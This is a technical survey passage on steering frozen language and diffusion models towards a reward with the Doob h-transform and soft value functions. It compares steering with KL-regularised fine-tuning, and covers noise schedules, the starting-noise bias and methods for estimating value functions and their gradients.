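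The logarithmic substitution is much older than diffusion models. In *Exit Probabilities and Optimal Stochastic Control*, Fleming (1978) wanted to estimate the chance that a particle with slight random motion leaves a region through a given part of its boundary. He took a function g that solves a linear equation and set J = −ε log g, where ε measures the strength of the noise. He proved that J is the lowest total penalty in a problem where a controller chooses the particle's drift and is penalised for departing from the original one. To favour one exit, he set no penalty for leaving through it and a large penalty for leaving elsewhere. Fleming noted that E. Hopf had used a similar substitution to solve Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow.

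### Examples with Brownian motion

Take standard Brownian motion in one dimension as the base model, starting at 0, so that b = 0, σ = 1 and the end point has distribution N(0, 1), normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Let β = 1 and let the reward be r(x) = ax for some number a. From x at time t, the end point is normal with mean x and variance 1 − t, and the average of the exponential is

h(x, t) = exp( ax + a²(1 − t)/2 )

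The gradient of log h is a at every point and time, so the steered process is Brownian motion with constant drift a, and its endpoint has distribution N(a, 1). Multiplying the density of N(0, 1) by exp(ax) and rescaling gives the same distribution. The KL penalty is half the squared drift integrated over one unit of time, which is a²/2. The average reward is a², so the objective is a²/2, which equals log Z = log h(0, 0). With a = 2, the average reward is 4 and the KL penalty is 2.

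Another control is zero until t = 1/2 and 2a afterwards. It also gives the final distribution N(a, 1), so the end points alone can't distinguish the two controls, but its penalty is ½ × 4a² × ½ = a², twice as large.

This limits the claim that every fine-tuned model is a steered base model. For text, the two agree at every token. For diffusion, some reward makes the steered base model match the fine-tuned model's distribution of finished outputs, provided that fine-tuning keeps σ and the starting point and never produces an output that the base model cannot. But if training produced a late push like this one, the steered model would reach those outputs by different paths than the fine-tuned model.

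For the second example, require the path to end at a given point y. The h-function is now the probability density of reaching y from x in the remaining time, which is proportional to exp(−(y − x)²/(2(1 − t))) / √(1 − t). The added drift is

∇log h(x, t) = (y − x)/(1 − t)

which is the distance left to cover divided by the time left. The resulting process is the Brownian bridge. Its pull strengthens near the end if the path is still far from y.

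The KL cost of the bridge is infinite, because the base model ends exactly at y with probability zero. At time t, the bridge is normal with mean ty and variance t(1 − t), so the average squared control is y² + t/(1 − t), and the integral of the second term up to t = 1 diverges. The h-transform still defines the process, but it no longer solves a control problem with a finite optimum.

Simulating the bridge also shows the error from taking finite steps. With 100 equal steps, the last step sets the mean exactly at y but then adds noise with standard deviation 0.1, so the path misses y. The exact ratio rule would also shrink the noise as the end approached and remove it on the last step.

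Doob worked out a related example in 1957. He took h to be the Green's function of a chosen point, which is the probability density of being at that point, integrated over all time. Almost every path of the transformed process reaches the point in a random but finite time.

The cost becomes finite if y measures the end point with normal error of variance s². The drift is then (y − x)/(1 − t + s²), and with s² = 1 the end point has distribution N(y/2, 1/2). *DEFT* (Denker, Vargas and colleagues, 2024) calls this extension to noisy measurements the generalised h-transform and applies it to image reconstruction, where the measurement may be a damaged or low-resolution picture.

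A third case shows that the best control can depend on the noise in a less obvious way. Give the base process a constant noise level σ and require it to end at either 1 or −1. Write τ = σ²(1 − t) for the variance still to come. The added drift is

(tanh(x/τ) − x) / (1 − t)

where tanh is a curve that climbs from −1 to 1. Near the midpoint x = 0, this drift points back towards the midpoint as long as τ is above 1, and away from it once τ is below 1. If σ² = 2, steering holds the path near the middle for the first half of the time and only then sends it towards one of the targets. An earlier move would often be wasted, because the remaining noise could carry the path to the other side.

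Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005) found a critical noise level of this kind, at which the optimal control changes qualitatively. Kappen treated the noise as a temperature and wrote the solution as a path integral, a weighted sum over all the paths the uncontrolled system could take. The solution can therefore be computed by simulating many uncontrolled paths and averaging. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the idea from work on quantum mechanics to robot learning. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues cite Kappen for the formula that expresses the value function in terms of the base process.

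### Classifier guidance

Classifier guidance steers an image generator towards a label, such as "dog". At each step, a classifier estimates the probability that the current noisy image shows a dog, and the sampler adds the gradient of the log of that probability to the score.

This is the h-transform for the reward that turns tilting into Bayes' rule: the log-probability of the label given the finished image, with β = 1. The h-function is then the probability of the label given the current state:

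h(x, t) = P(label | X_t = x)

In *A Stochastic Analysis Approach to Conditional Diffusion Guidance*, Tang and Xu (2024) derive the drift for the all-or-nothing case without control theory. They define h(x, t) as the probability that a sample at x at time t ends up in a chosen set, such as the images with a given label. They then use Bayes' rule to get the steered rule for each move, which gives the added drift σ²∇log h.

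Developers train the classifier on real images with noise added, rather than using an ordinary image classifier, because h takes noisy images as input. The trained classifier matches h if the sampler exactly reverses the noising process, because the sampler's completions of a noisy image then have the same distribution as the clean images it could have come from. The same gradient is the difference between two scores, one for noisy images with the label and one for all noisy images. Classifier-free guidance, which Lu also covers, uses this difference and needs no classifier.

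People often multiply the guidance term by a factor w greater than 1 to make the label show more clearly. Lu points out that this no longer gives the matching tilted distribution. Scaling the gradient by w raises h to the power w at each noise level, whereas the exact rule for a stronger tilt (β = 1/w) raises the label's probability to the power w for each finished image and then averages. The two generally agree only when w = 1.

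The scaled drift can differ greatly from the exact drift, as in the example of Brownian motion with a noisy measurement. With s² = 1 and w = 4, the exact drift is (y − x)/(1 − t + 0.25), and the path ends at N(0.80y, 0.20). The scaled drift is 4(y − x)/(1 − t + 1), which is 2.5 times the exact drift at the start. With this drift, the path ends at about N(0.94y, 0.14), so its mean is too close to y and its variance is too small. A model fine-tuned to the optimum for β = 1/4 would produce N(0.80y, 0.20).

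### Diffusion over discrete data

Text, DNA and protein sequences are discrete, so they have no gradient to follow, and discrete diffusion models instead jump from one sequence to another. A masked diffusion model, for example, starts with every position hidden and fills positions in at random times. The base model sets a rate Q(x → x′) for each possible jump from x to x′, and the probability of that jump in a short time δ is approximately Q(x → x′)δ.

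The steered rule applies directly to the jumps, so the rates become

Q_steer(x → x′) = Q(x → x′) h(x′, t) / h(x, t)

The sampler stays put with whatever probability is left over. In terms of the soft value, each rate grows or shrinks by the factor exp((V(x′, t) − V(x, t))/β). Lu describes this difference in value as the counterpart of the gradient in the continuous case. The linear equation for h also survives, with a sum over jumps in place of the derivatives in space:

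∂_t h(x, t) + Σ_{x′} Q(x → x′) [ h(x′, t) − h(x, t) ] = 0

Suppose a masked diffusion model has the same output distribution as the two-token language model, with the same reward of ln 6 for AB. While both positions are hidden, h is 1.5. Either position may be filled first. Filling the first position with A raises h to 2, so steering multiplies the rate of that jump by 1.33. Filling it with B lowers h to 1, so steering multiplies that rate by 0.67. If the second position is filled first and becomes A, the finished text cannot be AB, so h is 1. If it becomes B, the base model completes the text to AB with probability 0.10/0.35, so h is (0.6 + 0.25)/0.35 = 2.43 and the rate is multiplied by 1.62. When the second position is filled first, it is therefore B with probability 0.35 × 1.62 = 0.567, which is the combined tilted probability of AB and BB.

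Two positions in a sequence almost never change in the same very short step, so Uehara and colleagues consider only jumps that change one position. The number of these jumps is about the length of the sequence times the size of the alphabet. For a protein of 100 amino acids, drawn from the usual 20, that is about 2,000 values of h per step instead of 20^100. Uehara and colleagues add that even this can take too much computation in practice. They credit Nisonoff and colleagues with the algorithm, and Wang and colleagues with the proof that the process with these rates is also the optimum of KL-regularised fine-tuning.

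## When a perfect value function is not enough

The derivation for diffusion models assumed that every path starts from the same point, but a real image generator starts each image from fresh random noise. With a random start, even an exact h-function can give the wrong distribution. The proofs also assumed that the model controls every step, that steering and fine-tuning use the same temperature and base model, and that the network can represent the corrected steps.

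### The starting noise

Let the starting noise X_0 have density p_0, and fix one starting point x_0. The earlier argument applies from there, so the optimal control gives the final image x_1 the density

p*(x_1 | x_0) = p_base(x_1 | x_0) exp(r(x_1)/β) / h(x_0, 0)

The control cannot change how often the sampler starts at x_0. Multiplying by p_0(x_0) therefore gives the joint density of start and end:

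p*(x_0, x_1) = p_base(x_0, x_1) exp(r(x_1)/β) / h(x_0, 0)

In the tilted distribution the divisor is the constant Z, but here it depends on the start, which adds a factor of exp(−V(x_0, 0)/β) to the joint density. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting error the initial value function bias. Every start keeps its original share of the output, however good or bad its completions are, so if high-reward images come mostly from a few starts, the sampler produces too few of those images.

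A language model also has a random start, because users send different prompts. But its target is a separate tilted distribution for each prompt, each with its own Z, so steering should not change the distribution of prompts. For images, the target is a single distribution over all starts together.

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the error. Suppose the base sampler's final output is

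X_1 = c X_0 + s ξ, with c² + s² = 1

where X_0 and ξ are independent standard normal draws. The number c measures how much of the starting noise survives to the end, and ξ stands for all the noise added on the way. The base model's outputs have distribution N(0, 1). With reward r(x) = ax and β = 1, the tilted distribution is N(a, 1). From a fixed start x_0, however, the end point has distribution N(cx_0, s²), and tilting that moves its mean by only as². Averaged over starts, the controlled sampler produces N(as², 1).

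With c = 0.8, s = 0.6 and a = 2, the mean is 0.72 instead of 2. A stronger control could shift every sample up by 2 and produce N(2, 1). With fixed starts, the penalty for this control is a²/(2s²) = 5.56, although the KL divergence between the two output distributions is only 2. The objective would fall from 0.72 to −1.56, so the optimal control makes the smaller shift.

If s = 0, as is usual for flow matching models, the starting point determines the final output and the mean does not move. The control enters through σ, so it has no effect when σ = 0.

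Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, calculate the same bias for normally distributed data and a reward of minus the squared distance to a target point. With data from N(0, 1), β = 1 and c = 0.8 again, exact tilting moves the mean 67% of the way to the target and shrinks the variance to 0.33. According to their formulas, control from untilted starts moves the mean only 42% of the way and leaves a variance of 0.43. They prove that, in this setting, every noise schedule that leaves the final sample dependent on its starting point produces both the wrong mean and the wrong variance.

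### Tilting the starting distribution

One remedy is to correct the starting noise as well. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) learns a new starting distribution along with the added drift. Tang shows that the two problems separate. The first is to find the best control from each starting point, which gives V(x_0, 0). The second is to choose the starting distribution ν that maximises

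E_ν[V(X_0, 0)] − β KL(ν ‖ p_0)

This has the same form as the objective J, with V in place of the reward, so its solution is p_0(x_0) h(x_0, 0)/Z. The new factor of h cancels the divisor in the joint density, so the final images follow the tilted distribution. Uehara and colleagues reach the same result by treating the draw of starting noise as one more step to correct, like the first token of a text.

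In the example, h(x_0, 0) is proportional to exp(acx_0), so the tilted start has distribution N(ac, 1). With the same numbers as before, its mean is 1.6. The start contributes 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 to the final mean and the control contributes 0.72, for a total of 2. The penalties are also 1.28 for the start and 0.72 for the control, and their sum is the KL divergence of the tilted distribution. With a deterministic sampler, the entire change in the final distribution comes from tilting the start.

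The tilted start is hard to sample. Pure noise is easy to sample, but reweighting it can make it about as complicated as the tilted distribution of images. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this remedy needs an auxiliary model just to produce starting points.

### The memoryless noise schedule

Their own remedy is to choose the sampling noise so that the starting noise X_0 and the final image X_1 are independent under the base model. They call such a sampler memoryless. Every starting point then has the same distribution of final images, so h(x_0, 0) = Z for every x_0 and the bias disappears. In the example, c = 0 and s = 1, so the mean moves by the full amount a.

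The schedule depends on how pretraining mixed images with noise. If the weights at time t are k_t on the image and m_t on the noise, the memoryless schedule is

σ(t)² = 2 m_t ( m_t k_t′/k_t − m_t′ )

where a prime marks the rate of change. For the common choice k_t = t and m_t = 1 − t, this gives σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t). The noise level is 14.1 at t = 0.01, 1.41 at t = 0.5 and 0.47 at t = 0.9. It is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end.

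Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, explain why this works. Pretraining defines a noising process that turns an image into noise independent of that image. With the memoryless schedule, the sampler runs this process exactly in reverse, so its starting noise and final image are also independent. Other schedules give the same distribution of images at each time but a different joint distribution across times. In Beyler and Bach's example with two clusters of data, a deterministic sampler's starting noise already determines the cluster, whereas with the memoryless sampler the cluster isn't determined until partway through.

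Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that if fine-tuning solves the control problem with exactly this schedule σ, developers can sample from the resulting model with any noise schedule, including none, and still get the tilted distribution. No other fine-tuning schedule guarantees this.

The reason is that the optimal control reweights each path by its final image alone. Given the final image, the path still follows the original noising process. The fine-tuned sampler is therefore the exact reversal of noising applied to tilted images, and it has the drift that pretraining on tilted images would have produced. From that drift, developers can recover the new score,

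new score = old score + ∇log h

and build a sampler with any other σ, just as they can for an ordinary diffusion model.

The same formula can steer a frozen deterministic sampler. Dandapanthula and Boffi add ½σ²∇log h to its velocity, with σ and h both taken from the memoryless process. In the one-dimensional example, a sampler steered this way produces N(a, 1) from ordinary starting noise. But h must average over the many completions the memoryless sampler could produce. Using the deterministic sampler's single completion would give a different h.

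The infinite noise at the start is a problem in code, and Dandapanthula and Boffi note that practitioners use other schedules for this reason. The resulting bias depends on the schedule. For standard normal data and a constant σ, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formula gives c² = exp(−πσ²/2) when k_t = t and m_t = 1 − t. The mean moves by 0.79a with σ = 1 and by 0.998a with σ = 2. The bias can matter more for real images. When Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned with σ = 1, the model scored 0.009 on its training reward, compared with 0.882 with the memoryless schedule.

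*Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) weakens the noise instead. It proves that multiplying the memoryless variance by 1 − κ, for any 0 ≤ κ < 1, keeps start and end independent, so the tilted distribution is still correct if sampling uses the same weaker noise. But switching to another schedule after fine-tuning no longer gives the correct distribution. In the example, fine-tuning with weakened noise and then sampling without noise moves the mean by 2a/(2 − κ), which is a third too far when κ = 0.5.

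### Deterministic control

Large early noise also requires many sampling steps. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' tests with 10 steps, the base model's average reward was −2.28 with memoryless noise and −1.39 without noise. With 100 steps, both were −0.88. Many current image generators use few steps and no noise, so a noisy fine-tuning process suits them poorly.

In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tune the deterministic sampler directly. They add the control to the velocity without first multiplying the control by σ, so it can change the output even when σ = 0. They report much faster convergence and also try penalties that grow faster than the square of the control. Training only on the last few steps cuts the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds for FLUX.2-Klein, a 4-billion-parameter image generator.

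They say that the result is not the tilted distribution. Adjusting the strength of the penalty cannot fix this in general. In the earlier example with standard normal data and the squared-distance reward, when the strength is set to move the mean by the correct 67%, deterministic control with a quadratic penalty shrinks the variance to 0.11, while exact tilting gives 0.33. The variance is too small under deterministic control because every starting point moves two-thirds of the way to the target and no noise spreads the outputs out again. The method may still be a good way to raise rewards, but its outputs will not match those of a steered model that samples the tilted distribution.

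### When the environment supplies some of the steps

When an AI agent searches the web, it chooses the query and the search engine supplies the result. Suppose the agent in the two-token example chooses only the first token and the environment supplies the second, with the same probabilities as before. After A, the environment returns B 20% of the time, and the reward for AB is still ln 6.

The agent's average reward is 0.2 × 1.79 = 0.358 after A and 0 after B. It can change only its own choice, so with β = 1 the best probability of A is

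0.5 exp(0.358) / (0.5 exp(0.358) + 0.5) = 0.589

The h-transform chooses A with probability 0.667. It reweights whole histories, so it also raises the probability of B after A from 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.667 is the right probability for the first step only if that second change happens too. But the environment still produces B after A with probability 0.2, so the agent gets AB with probability 0.667 × 0.2 = 0.133, instead of the 0.4 in the tilted distribution. Its objective is 0.182, barely above the 0.179 for leaving the model unchanged, while the best choice achieves 0.195. No agent could reach the tilted distribution, since even one that always chose A would get AB only 20% of the time.

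The agent cannot steer the second token, so putting the average reward in the exponent is correct here, although it is a mistake for ordinary text.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the error to conditioning on success. Conditioning changes the probabilities of both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, as if the agent could influence those responses, subject to a penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this effect as giving too much weight to unlikely favourable outcomes.

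The resulting behaviour can be reckless. Suppose a base model chooses equally often between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is −4. With β = 1, its soft value is log(0.1e⁵ + 0.9e⁻⁵) = 2.70, because the exponential makes the rare win dominate. The h-transform therefore chooses the gamble 85% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the best policy.

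Levine's correction, like Dai and Du's, holds the environment's probabilities fixed and averages V over its responses. With a reward only at the end, the values become

Q(s, a) = E[V(s′)], V(s) = β log Σ_a p_base(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where s′ is the situation after the environment responds to action a. If each action has only one possible result, the average does nothing and the equations reduce to those for text. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) likewise finds that conditioning gives the optimal control when the system is deterministic.

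Steering with the corrected values multiplies p_base(a | s) by exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). Ideal fine-tuning on the same objective still reaches the same policy, but the resulting distribution of histories differs from the tilted one.

The starting noise of a diffusion model and the responses of an outside search engine are both random, but a developer can change the distribution of only the noise.

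### The same temperature and the same base model

Steering and fine-tuning match only if they use the same β. If β differs, they have different target distributions, and a better value estimate will not remove that difference.

Steering and fine-tuning also need the same base model, both for the KL penalty and for the completions that h averages over. People often break this condition by fine-tuning a model and then steering the result towards the same reward. The second correction multiplies the weights again, so AB in the two-token example gets a weight of 36 instead of 6, and its probability rises to 0.80. Applying the same correction twice has the same effect as halving the temperature. Sampling settings also count as part of the base model, because they change the probabilities that steering corrects.

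In diffusion models, β must also stay constant throughout generation. Beyler and Bach vary it, penalizing the control more heavily early on, when the sampler determines the coarse features of an image, and less near the end, when it fills in details. When β varies this way, the logarithmic substitution no longer makes the control equation linear, so the usual h-function does not give the optimal control.

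Beyler and Bach object to the tilted distribution itself. Suppose the data form two equally common clusters centred on the same line, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, and the reward is minus half the squared distance from the line. With β = 1, tilting gives the narrow cluster two-thirds of the samples however far apart the clusters are, even though moving samples towards the line within each cluster would also have raised the reward. In their experiments on simulated clusters and handwritten digits, the varying penalty gave a better trade-off between reward and balance.

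### Outputs the base model cannot produce

With the KL penalty, neither steering nor fine-tuning can produce an output that has probability zero under the base model, so the two still agree. They differ when fine-tuning drops the penalty or trains on new examples, because it can then teach the model outputs that no h-function could make the frozen model produce.

Ordinary sampling settings can cause the same mismatch. Suppose a steering program first discards every token with a probability below 0.25. In the two-token example, this removes B after A, so steering can never produce AB. A model fine-tuned against the full base distribution produces AB 40% of the time.

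The opposite problem is a reward that grows so fast that Z is infinite. If the base distribution is N(0, 1) and the reward is x², Z is finite only when the temperature β is greater than 2. When β is 2 or less, no tilted distribution exists and the objective has no maximum, because widening the distribution keeps increasing it.

### Steps the network cannot represent

The corrected step's distribution can have a shape that the model's own steps never have, because those steps are usually restricted in one of two ways, which Uehara and colleagues describe. A standard image diffusion model draws each step from a normal distribution with a fixed variance, and a masked diffusion model fills the positions in a sequence independently within each step.

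Suppose a masked model fills two positions at once, putting A in the first with probability 0.5 and B in the second with probability 0.35. With a weight of 6 on AB, the tilted distribution gives AB a probability of 0.56, A in the first position 0.733, and B in the second 0.653. A network that fills the positions independently with these last two probabilities writes AB only 0.733 × 0.653 = 48% of the time. Steering can produce the tilted distribution by reweighting all four pairs together, but fine-tuning the network without changing its form cannot.

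Smaller steps reduce the problem. A masked model that fills one position at a time doesn't have to coordinate positions within a step, and the corrected step of an image model gets closer to a normal distribution as the steps shrink. But more steps take more computation, and the network must still represent the correction at every noise level. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact tilting of diffusion models is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards, so there is probably no efficient general method.

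Missing information has a similar effect. Levine notes that an agent may observe only part of its situation, and so must act the same way in states with different values. Optimising the objective then gives the closest match such an agent can achieve. A steering program with access to the whole state could choose differently in each state, and would no longer match the fine-tuned agent.

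## Estimating the value and applying it to a frozen model

Uehara and colleagues point out two practical obstacles to exact steering. Nobody has the exact value function, and even with it, no program could compute the corrected probabilities, because that would require evaluating every possible next image. Developers therefore need to estimate h and sample with the estimate, and errors in either step can move the outputs away from the tilted distribution. Below, ĥ and V̂ are estimates of the h-function and the soft value.

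### Regression on finished outputs

The most direct method is supervised learning. A developer runs the base model many times, scores the finished outputs and keeps the partial outputs from along the way. A network f then takes a partial output s and learns to predict the weight of the finished output x that it led to, by minimising the average of

( exp(r(x)/β) − f(s) )²

The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean, so f(s) approaches h(s) with enough data and a flexible enough network. In the two-token example, about 80% of the texts that start with A have weight 1 and 20% have weight 6, so f(A) settles near 2. Most of the computation goes into generating texts and training the network before steering begins. During steering, each partial output takes one evaluation of f, and f can be small. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) steers a 70-billion-parameter language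 model with a 1-billion-parameter value network.

Low temperatures make the regression harder. At β = 0.25, AB has a weight of 6⁴ = 1,296 and h(A) is 260. A training set that happened to contain no AB would give f(A) = 1. Zhou and colleagues therefore learn the distribution of rewards among the base model's completions and compute the average weight from that. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the network only has to learn the probability p of a correct answer, and

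h = 1 − p + p exp(1/β)

Since p does not depend on β, one network works for every temperature. But the exponential magnifies errors in p. At β = 0.1, h is 3.2 if p is 0.0001 and 23 if p is 0.001.

Steering also leads to prefixes that the base model rarely writes, so the network has seen little training data for them. *Q♯* collects this data by having the current steered model write each training text up to a random position and the base model write the rest. The reward is then a correct sample for estimating h at a prefix that steering visits.

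*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also collects new data with the steered model, but lets that model write the whole text. The network then learns the average reward when steering continues to the end, without subtracting the KL penalty for that steering. In the running example, the ideal steered model earns an average reward of 1.075 after A, while the soft value is only 0.693. Using 1.075 in the steered rule would raise the probability of A to 0.75, instead of the correct 0.67.

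### Soft Q-learning

Soft Q-learning trains the network on its own estimates one step later. By the averaging equation, h(s) is the average of h over the base model's next steps. The program therefore trains f(s) towards f(s′), where s′ is the next partial output, and uses the known value exp(r(x)/β) for finished outputs. It repeats the regression until information from the rewards has reached the estimates at the start of the output. This produces the same kind of network as before, and steering with it takes the same amount of computation.

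For text, the program can use the base model's probabilities to average exactly over the next token, so the training texts don't have to come from the base model. But errors at later steps become part of the training targets for earlier ones. If f(A) is 2.4 instead of 2, the target for the empty prefix is 1.7 instead of 1.5. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of training "notoriously unstable with deep networks" and avoid it, since the base model's completions already supply a fixed target.

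### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a network they call a prefix scorer, but it estimates a different quantity, the average reward of the base model's completions:

U(s) = E_base[ r(x) | s ]

At each prefix, they look for the next-token distribution q that maximises

Σ_a q(a) U(sa) − U(s) − β KL( q ‖ p_base(· | s) )

The first two terms give the expected improvement in U, and the last is the penalty for this one token. Their formula weights the improvement by λ = 1/β instead of weighting the penalty by β. They prove that the unique solution is p_base(a | s) exp(U(sa)/β), rescaled to sum to 1 over a.

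CD-FUDGE and CD-Q train the scorer differently. CD-FUDGE has the base model write texts, then trains the scorer to predict each text's final reward from every prefix. CD-Q trains the score U(s) of a prefix s towards the average of U(sa), where a is a next token drawn from the base model, so it can use stored texts from any source.

Controlled Decoding and Han and colleagues' value augmented sampling use the same formula, so both miss the fine-tuning optimum. In the running example, Controlled Decoding gives AB a probability of 0.353 instead of 0.4, even with a perfect prefix scorer. The gap can grow as β falls. At β = 0.25, the optimum of J produces AB 99% of the time, and Controlled Decoding only 80%. Steering would almost always choose B after A, but U(A) is still calculated as if B followed only 20% of the time.

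Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token formulation is more restrictive than the objective for whole responses. Zhou and colleagues object that Controlled Decoding may never reach the KL-regularised optimum, even with unlimited data. Both can be true because Controlled Decoding exactly solves the token-by-token problem. The average reward is also easier to learn than h because it has no exponential, which would let a rare completion dominate the average.

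### Scoring the predicted clean image

Diffusion models allow a value estimate with no extra training. At each step, the network already predicts the clean image from the noisy one. This prediction, also called the Tweedie estimate, is the posterior mean, the average of all the clean images that the noisy one could become. The program scores the predicted image with the reward model and uses the score as V̂. This adds only one reward evaluation per estimate, plus a backward pass through both networks if steering needs the gradient.

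The method ignores the remaining uncertainty. Early in generation, the predicted output is a blurry average of many possible sharp images, and its reward may be a poor estimate of theirs. Suppose a process ends at 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the reward is 1 at both points and 0 between them. The predicted output is the average, 0, so the estimated value is 0, although every completion earns a reward of 1.

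The method can also make steering too strong. Suppose that, from the current state, the final output is normal with mean m and variance v, and the reward is −(x − y)² for some target y. Averaging the exponential gives

V = −(m − y)² / (1 + 2v/β) + a term that does not depend on m

Scoring the predicted output gives −(m − y)², whose gradient is too large by a factor of 1 + 2v/β. With β = 1 and v = 1, the gradient is three times as large as it should be. The factor falls to 1 only at the end, when no uncertainty is left. With a linear reward, scoring the predicted output omits only a term that does not depend on m, so the gradient is correct throughout.

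### Fresh rollouts and the logarithm

A program can also finish the current partial output k times with the base model and average the weights:

ĥ(s) = (1/k) Σ exp(r(x_i)/β)

where x_1 to x_k are the completions, or rollouts. This needs no training and works immediately with a new reward. But the program has to generate and score k completions for every partial output it evaluates, at every step.

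The average is unbiased: over many repetitions, its mean is h(s). The logarithm of the average is biased, though. The logarithm curve flattens as it rises, so an overestimate of h raises log ĥ by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. As a result, log ĥ is too low on average. In the example, after the first token A with β = 1:

| Rollouts | Average of log ĥ(A) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.358 |
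| 4 | 0.567 |
| 16 | 0.661 |
| Exact value | 0.693 |

With a single rollout, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so V̂ is the reward of that rollout. The average of V̂ is then U(A), the quantity that Controlled Decoding uses.

Working with ĥ directly doesn't remove the bias, because the steered rule still divides by a sum of estimates. Suppose the program makes one rollout after each possible first token. Then ĥ(B) is always 1, while ĥ(A) is 1 80% of the time and 6 the other 20%. The program picks A with probability 1/2 when ĥ(A) is 1 and with probability 6/7 when it is 6. On average, it picks A with probability 0.571 instead of 0.667.

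### Estimating the gradient

Steering a continuous diffusion model requires ∇log h, which equals ∇h/h. The program can estimate h from rollouts as above, and there are two common ways to estimate ∇h.

The plug-in estimator expresses each rollout as a function of the current state and random noise, then differentiates the weight through that function. This requires a differentiable reward and a compute-intensive backward pass through the rest of the generation process.

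The REINFORCE estimator multiplies each rollout's weight by the gradient of log p(x_i | x), the log-probability of ending at x_i from the current state x. It never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a physical simulation or another black box. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) introduces a method called DOIT that estimates ∇h and h separately and sets a minimum for the denominator, because the ratio ∇ĥ/ĥ can become very large when ĥ is close to zero.

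Both estimators divide by ĥ, which generally makes them biased. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate this bias for the plug-in estimator with the memoryless schedule. In the earlier example with standard normal data and the squared-distance reward, steering with one rollout per step moves the mean 108% of the way to the target, instead of the correct 67%, and shrinks the variance to 0.14 instead of 0.33. Taking smaller steps averages out the randomness of the rollouts but leaves the bias. In this setting, the gradient from a single rollout is on average the same as the gradient from the predicted clean sample, and both are too strong by a factor of 1 + 2v/β.

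Using more rollouts reduces the bias only slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that going from one rollout to k shifts the outputs by at most a constant times √(log k), so correcting a large bias can take a huge number of rollouts. They propose dividing the strength of the reward by 1 + 2v/β, which requires no extra computation. This correction is exact for normal data with the same variance in every direction. For real images v is unknown, so they treat the spread of the data as a setting to tune.

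They tested this on FLUX.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, using a reward for blue pixels. Ordinary plug-in steering washed out a fox's orange fur, while the corrected version kept the fur orange and turned the sweater and background blue. They report that the correction reduced this kind of over-optimisation at least as well as eight rollouts, with an eighth of the computation per step.

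The correction doesn't help the plug-in estimator shift probability between distant groups of outputs. Suppose the base model produces two well-separated clusters equally often, one positive and one negative, and the reward is 0 for positive outputs and −3 for negative ones. With β = 1, exact tilting puts 95% of the outputs on the positive side. Plug-in steering leaves the split at 50–50, however many rollouts it uses, because the reward's gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundary.

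REINFORCE can work with a flat reward, but it is also biased. *Steepest Guidance* reports a large bias for normal data with a linear reward, a case where the plug-in estimator is unbiased. With one rollout and no minimum on the denominator, the same weight appears in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The estimate is then ∇log p(x_1 | x), which averages to zero and contains no information about the reward.

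Learning h in advance avoids these rollouts, but the network's slopes must then be accurate as well as its values, since a small ripple in ĥ can have a steep gradient. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (2026) learns h and takes the gradient of its logarithm. Its samples were closer to the target than those produced by scoring the predicted clean sample or by a particle method, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

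### Steepest guidance

*Steepest Guidance* avoids the division by following a different direction. Its added drift is

(σ²/β) ∇E_base[ r(X_1) | X_t = x ]

which is the gradient of the average reward instead of the soft value. The estimate from k rollouts is

(σ²/β) (1/k) Σ r(x_i) ∇log p(x_i | x)

The estimate is unbiased for any k if the rollouts come from the base model's exact distribution of final outputs given x. Practical image samplers only approximate that distribution, so they introduce some bias.

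The formula gives the push over the next instant that most improves reward minus penalty, assuming the base model runs on its own afterwards. Controlled Decoding applies the same criterion to the next token. With both methods, the resulting distribution generally differs from the tilted one.

In one test, the base distribution had clusters centred at −3 and 3, and the reward was 10 for positive outputs. Steering with an estimated h-function sometimes led to the wrong cluster. Steepest guidance reached the right one, but the outputs did not match the tilted distribution. A regularised version, which adds noise and a pull along the base model's score, nearly matched it. The paper proves that this version approaches the KL-regularised optimum as the guidance gets stronger, under technical conditions that cover ordinary average rewards.

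The unregularised version raised image rewards the most. On FLUX.1 with four rollouts per step, the average score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences, rose from 0.05 to 1.66. DOIT raised it to 0.45, and SVDD, which selects among candidate steps, raised it to 0.92. These averages cover 32 images for one prompt and measure reward, not closeness to the tilted distribution. The paper notes that the KL divergence of the final images can't be measured directly.

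### Reweighting tokens and candidate steps

Steering text generation with a value estimate ĥ means multiplying each next-token probability by ĥ(sa) and rescaling. If the value network has to read the whole prefix with the new token added, this takes one evaluation for each token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 or more. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) therefore scores only the k most likely tokens under the base model.

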